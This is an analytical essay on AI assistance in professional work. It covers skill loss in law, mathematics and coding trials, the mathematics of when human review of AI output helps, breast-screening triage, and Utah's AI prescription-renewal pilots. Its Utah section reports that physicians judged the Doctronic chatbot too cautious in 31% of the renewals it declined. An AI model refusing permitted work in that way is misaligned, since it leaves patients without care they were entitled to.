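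In the final task, everyone used AI to revise their memos. Weaker memos tended to improve and stronger ones to get worse. In an article on the trial, the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas reports that the lowest scorers gained nearly two points and the highest lost as many as eight. Schwarcz suspects that, after nearly three hours of work and with 20 minutes left, students too readily accepted changes that made precise sentences vaguer. Writers are also bad at noticing ambiguity in their own work, because they know what they meant.

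Nobody in this part of the trial revised without AI, so there was no comparison group. Tired students might have spoiled good memos even without AI. Some of the pattern would also appear if revision changed nothing, because a memo that got a very high mark partly by luck will usually get a lower one on a second marking, and one that got a very low mark partly by bad luck will usually get a higher one. The result gives a partner reason to compare an AI's revision with her original line by line before signing it, but it doesn't show how much damage the AI does.

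### The skill that nobody tested

The Minnesota result looks like a contradiction of the other experiments until one compares what the AI did with what the researchers later tested.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What people later did without it | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Solved mathematics problems | Solved mathematics problems | 17% lower |
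| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Gave hints on mathematics problems | Solved mathematics problems | About the same |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved fraction problems on request | Solved fraction problems | 6 points lower |
| Shen and Tamkin | Wrote or explained code | Answered questions about the code library | 17 points lower |
| Minnesota trial | Summarised legal sources | Applied the law, with the summary to hand | 24% higher |

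In Turkey and in the fraction experiments, people later had to do the task that the AI had been doing for them. In Minnesota, the AI summarised the law and the students then applied it. Nobody asked them to summarise a second set of sources alone, where any loss of skill would most likely have appeared. The trial shows that AI can help with one step of a job without harming the next. It does not show whether students who always had AI summaries could still write their own, or tell when an AI's summary was wrong.

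The Minnesota students also did more of the work. They had to read the sources and check the draft, whereas someone typing "answer?" did no mathematics. They had at least a year of legal training too, while the programmers and the Turkish students were learning something new. Both differences fit the idea that people keep their skills if they continue to do the reasoning, but the trial didn't vary either. An experiment could easily vary the first by telling half the students to read the sources and letting the other half rely on the summary.

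All these experiments measured skill within minutes or hours. Schwarcz says he has no data yet on long-term effects on skill, which he considers the biggest risk. He also says he is somewhat cynical about whether many law firms care about their lawyers' long-term development. A firm that expects most of its associates to leave within a few years has little reason to pay for skills they will use elsewhere.

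### Scheduled practice without AI

One remedy is to have professionals do some of their work without the tool. Aviation adopted a version of this long ago. Airline pilots take regular simulator checks, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed. Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding that recent practice matters supports that advice. In medicine and law, the evidence for scheduled practice is still indirect, and the contrast between Poland and Japan shows that some unaided work may not be enough.

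How much harm it does to withhold AI from some cases depends on the task. A doctor who answers 40 messages a day loses very little if two arrive without a draft, because AI drafts haven't reliably saved time. But if doctors do one colonoscopy in ten without AI, and the rates in the 44 trials apply, they will find no adenoma in about eight of every 1,000 patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. Most of those growths would be small, but a hospital would need to explain to patients why some of them got the less sensitive examination.

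Deciding before seeing the AI's answer avoids most of this drawback, where the order of work allows it. A radiologist gets practice on every scan, and her patient still benefits from the AI. But she might try less hard, knowing that the AI will be used next. A hospital could check for this by occasionally giving her a scan with a known answer and no AI review afterward.

Old cases with established answers are safer still, and they provide feedback that live practice often lacks. A doctor who sends a reply about ibuprofen rarely finds out whether the advice was right, so answering more messages unaided may only make her faster. With an old case, she can see the correct answer at once. The cases should exercise the knowledge she needs to review drafts. Forgetting how to write a friendly opening line does no harm, but if she forgets what ibuprofen does to weak kidneys, the clinic can no longer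 rely on her to check the draft.

Practice cases can also be used to measure one person's skill, which is seldom possible with ordinary records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor's adenoma detection rate, a hospital would need about 820 procedures before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 before and 34 after. A set of 50 difficult recordings, chosen because experts agree on the answer, would reveal a serious loss much sooner.

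Greengrass also proposes periodic checks without AI, and wants hospitals to keep the everyday record of how clinicians reason with the tool separate from any assessment of their competence. If doctors expect managers to read that record, they will hide their doubts, and the record will be useless for learning. Separating the two is sensible for daily practice, but a hospital that relies on a doctor's sign-off also needs to know if she can no longer do the task. It therefore needs some formal checks whose results it can act on, like those airlines use.

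For trainees, the order of learning may matter more than the amount of practice. Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes and thinks students should learn to use it in their second and third years, after they have learned to question an argument on their own. According to GIPA, Stanford's first-year course in legal research and writing also excludes AI for a semester before introducing it. Neither policy is based on a trial that followed students into practice.

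One large experiment gives the idea some support. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) gave 1,053 first-year university students a business problem about selling their university's merchandise. Some first had a short lesson in causal reasoning, which taught them to explain why a plan should work and what would prove it wrong. Those students used the method whether or not they had ChatGPT. However, the researchers had told them to use the method, and they worked on the problem immediately after the lesson.

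The graders didn't reward the reasoning. ChatGPT raised the solutions' average grade by about 0.86 points on a five-point scale, from 2.09 without it, while the lesson had no positive effect. A law firm that judges juniors by their finished memos could make the same mistake, promoting people who produce good work with AI without learning whether they could find the error in a bad draft.

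## When does human review make decisions worse?

Practising without AI helps a doctor stay able to check a draft, but her checking helps patients only if she improves on the AI's answer. If the AI is right more often than she is, all three designs can leave patients worse off. Withholding hides answers that are mostly right, friction encourages her to doubt them, and a required signature lets her replace them. This is a serious objection because, even when the designs work as intended, a doctor who thinks hard about every case may still do worse than one who copies the AI. The problem also arises in law, where AI research products outscored lawyers in the 2025 Vals AI test.

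### Errors corrected and answers spoiled

Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. An error that the reviewer could have corrected does *k* times as much harm, on average, as a right answer that she spoils. Review reduces harm only when

*k* × *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, Reviewer B corrected 25% of the AI's errors and made 2% of its right answers wrong. The table shows what would happen if B kept those rates while the AI improved, assuming all mistakes are equally harmful.

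| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect of review | Highest *s* at which B breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 7 more right | 2.8% |
| 95% | 12.5 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 6.5 fewer right | 1.3% |
| 99% | 2.5 of 10 | 19.8 of 990 | 17.3 fewer right | 0.25% |

If an AI is 99% accurate, 1,000 answers will include 10 errors that a reviewer could correct and 990 right answers that she could make wrong. Even if she corrected all ten errors, she would do harm overall if she made more than about 1% of the right answers wrong. Review by reviewer B would be worthwhile only if the errors B corrects were about eight times as harmful as the ones B introduces.

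When a tool is very accurate, patients can therefore do better with a doctor who approves everything it drafts, and so never changes a right answer to a wrong one, than with a conscientious doctor who trusts her own judgment slightly too much.

In practice, B's rates would probably change. A reviewer who rarely sees an error may override less, which protects right answers but lets more wrong ones through. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The doctors who edited guardrailed AMIE's diagnoses worsened more of them than they improved, so their review failed the condition unless the few improvements mattered far more.

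### Experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. Two tasks from one of the studies show this pattern. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People could spot fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time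 alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

In most of the experiments, people chose from a fixed set of options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. Drafting a reply to a patient is partly this kind of task, so the average loss may not apply to it. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the experiments predate today's models.

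*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial from late 2023, found the same problem in medicine. Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30). The doctors who had the model seem to have wasted most of its advantage. In Everett and colleagues' later trial, doctors gained more from a customised version of GPT-4, so the loss isn't inevitable.

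### Comparisons from 2026

The best-known recent comparison of AI and doctors on real patients appeared in *Science* in April 2026. The researchers gave o1-preview and two doctors the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, as they stood at three stages of care (Smithsonian Magazine, *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*). The AI's diagnosis was correct or close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for the doctors, a difference of about nine patients (Semafor, *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses*, 2026). Working from records without examining the patients probably lowered the doctors' scores. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger.

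*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with a clinical tool called Doctorina and four general-purpose models on diagnosis and treatment in 150 primary care cases. The researchers scored the choice of tests and initial treatment from 0 to 100, on a scale they call exploratory.

| | Choice of tests | Initial treatment | Rated poor or very poor |
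|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 90.3 | 86.6 | 4.7% |
| Doctorina | 89.4 | 83.7 | 5.3% |
| Kimi | 86.4 | 82.4 | 5.3% |
| GPT | 80.5 | 73.2 | 6.7% |
| Gemini | 72.1 | 62.9 | 14.0% |
| Physicians | 66.9 | 61.2 | 20.7% |

The gap between the best and worst AI was almost as wide as the gap between the best AI and the physicians. To decide how much review it needs, a hospital therefore has to test the tool it uses rather than rely on the general claim that AI beats doctors.

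Neither comparison measures what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) provides some evidence. Its 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a citation that supported it, and 34% of the time when it didn't. But physicians who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time when the advice had such a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. Answers with supporting citations may differ from the others in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Still, the study suggests that reviewers are less likely to correct an AI's error when it looks well supported.

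A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve decisions if they make different mistakes. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. Pooling opinions also prevents any one doctor from overturning a right answer, which can happen when one doctor has the last word. But a clinic couldn't gather several opinions on every routine message, such as a question about ibuprofen.

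### Rare errors, missing facts and patients' values

One reply to the objection is that average accuracy hides rare but severe errors. An AI that is right in 99% of cases is still dangerous if some of its errors are as severe as the one in the draft that called a child's ketoacidosis a stomach bug. Such errors make *k* large in the condition for review, but that supports review only if reviewers catch them. The doctors in the simulated inbox missed most of the severe errors they were given. Doctors also make severe errors themselves. In the comparison on primary care cases, they made poor or very poor decisions about four times as often as the best AI.

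That comparison can't settle the matter, because 150 cases are too few to reveal a disaster that happens once in 1,000. A fault in a widely used tool can also affect patients at every clinic that uses it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only her own patients. Clinics therefore have good reason to keep looking for faults, but they could do that by examining a sample of cases.

Another reply is that test cases leave out what only the clinician knows. The AI in the *Science* study worked from text alone, while doctors in real life also use images and sounds, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes. Similarly, the university security analysts corrected their assistant because they knew what software their students used. This reply supports review by a doctor who has examined the patient or knows her history, but gives little support to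 review by one who has only read the same file as the AI. It also weakens as hospitals give their AI tools access to more of the patient's record.

Some decisions also have no correct answer. Suppose the patient with the sore knee has slightly weak kidneys and understands that ibuprofen could harm them, but a few tablets a month let her go hiking with her grandchildren. Whether she should take them depends partly on what she values. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, two doctors who worked on the Goh trial, argue in a 2026 *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary that treatment often involves choices like this. They write that "deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine" (quoted in UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026), and someone has to answer for the deviation. They expect AI to keep improving at diagnosis, and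 think the doctor's lasting role is to take responsibility for the risk of acting when the outcome is uncertain.

Parsons and Rodman are right that an accuracy score can't show which risks a patient should accept. When a doctor changes a standard recommendation to suit a patient, a study may even count the change as making a correct answer wrong. Their argument is strongest when the doctor talks with the patient, since she has to live with the risk. It is weaker when the doctor approves a message without asking what she wants. An AI could at least ask about her priorities, and a hurried doctor can misjudge them. Parsons and Rodman themselves say that ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the result, and a doctor who approves drafts automatically isn't doing that reasoning.

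Their argument also doesn't require a doctor to approve everything. Many decisions, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, do have a right answer, and for these the clinic could ask the doctor to review only the cases where she is most likely to help.

### Dividing the cases

Suppose an AI is 99% accurate on 1,000 cases, and eight of its ten errors fall among 100 cases that the clinic can identify as difficult. If B reviews only those 100 at the usual rates, B corrects two errors and spoils about 1.8 right answers. That roughly breaks even, whereas reviewing all 1,000 cases left 17 fewer right answers. If the time saved let B catch half of the errors in the difficult cases, B would correct four. No one would check the two errors among the other 900 cases, but under full review B would probably have missed them too, and would have spoiled about 18 right answers among those 900.

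Researchers have seldom tested dividing parts of the work between people and AI in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed did this. On average, the combinations in those three did better than either people or AI alone, but the result could easily have been due to chance.

The MASAI trial of breast screening provides better evidence. The comparison group had the standard two readers. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, then one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). This reduced the reading work by 44% (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

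*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which suggest that the saving didn't harm patients. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both. The rate of interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) was lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. AusDoc's headline is therefore too strong. The trial established only that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

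The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't separate the benefit of dividing the cases from the benefit of the marks. MASAI supports using one radiologist instead of two for lower-risk scans, but it didn't test using none, since a radiologist still read every scan. When the final results came out, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

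### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah plans to go further and let an AI act without a doctor's prior approval. In January 2026, the state launched a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic handles renewals of about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In the third, clinicians check only random samples.

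Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals in 1,000 requests, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them.

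These figures measure how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with the AI, not whether the renewals were right. Doctronic's data also include a higher figure, 97%, for cases in which at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. But the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. A fairer check would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first had approved.

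The state has started an independent evaluation. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If so, some of the objections probably reflect ordinary differences between doctors. But two doctors who read the same chatbot interview can miss the same thing, such as a kidney result that the patient forgot to mention. A state *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing health records, and the slides list improved records requirements among the changes to the pilot.

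The test for moving to the second phase is also too small to rule out rare disasters. The threshold was at first 250 prescriptions in total. It is now 250 for each group of medications, plus the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm a patient, a group's 250 cases would have only a 22% chance of including one. Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would add evidence slowly. If 10,000 renewals contained ten dangerous ones, the sample would include one on average, and the patient might already have taken the drug.

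These limits help explain the opposition to the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for its immediate suspension. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence showed they were safe. Utah refused to suspend the pilot, saying a physician was still reviewing every decision.

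In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. But seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, so the published results cover only renewals that a physician had checked first. The pilot's original term ran until October 2026, and continuing past that date required a new state decision.

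Utah has approved a pilot that lets an AI app from Nolla Health start treatment by prescribing creams and gels for acne that isn't severe, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). A physician will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app will issue prescriptions by itself and a physician will review them daily. After that, physicians will check a weekly sample. Acne is a sensible place to start, because the app can choose only from approved treatments and a wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in the article, notes that a state can't waive federal law and asks whether the app needs FDA review as a medical device.

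### Who answers for a prescription nobody read?

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, even if that physician never saw the case. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the physician approves it either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. Patients keep their right to sue, and the companies must carry insurance for harm from AI prescribing or set aside their own money to cover it. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes Doctronic fully responsible for operating and monitoring the service and requires it to cover the state agencies' losses from any claims.

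An injured patient therefore has someone to sue, although courts would still have to divide the liability. According to the abstract of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic in return for the company complying with the contract. The state can still end the pilot at any time.

When the physician's name is on a renewal she never saw, she can't have exercised judgment about that patient, because nothing in the patient's file could have changed what she did. She may have exercised judgment about the protocol, by deciding which drugs the AI may renew, which answers should stop a renewal and how many cases to check. It is fair to hold her accountable for those choices if she made them. If Doctronic's engineers change how the chatbot screens for side effects, the company should be accountable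 for the result. A physician who can't change the protocol or halt the renewals would have no part in the thousands of decisions made under her name.
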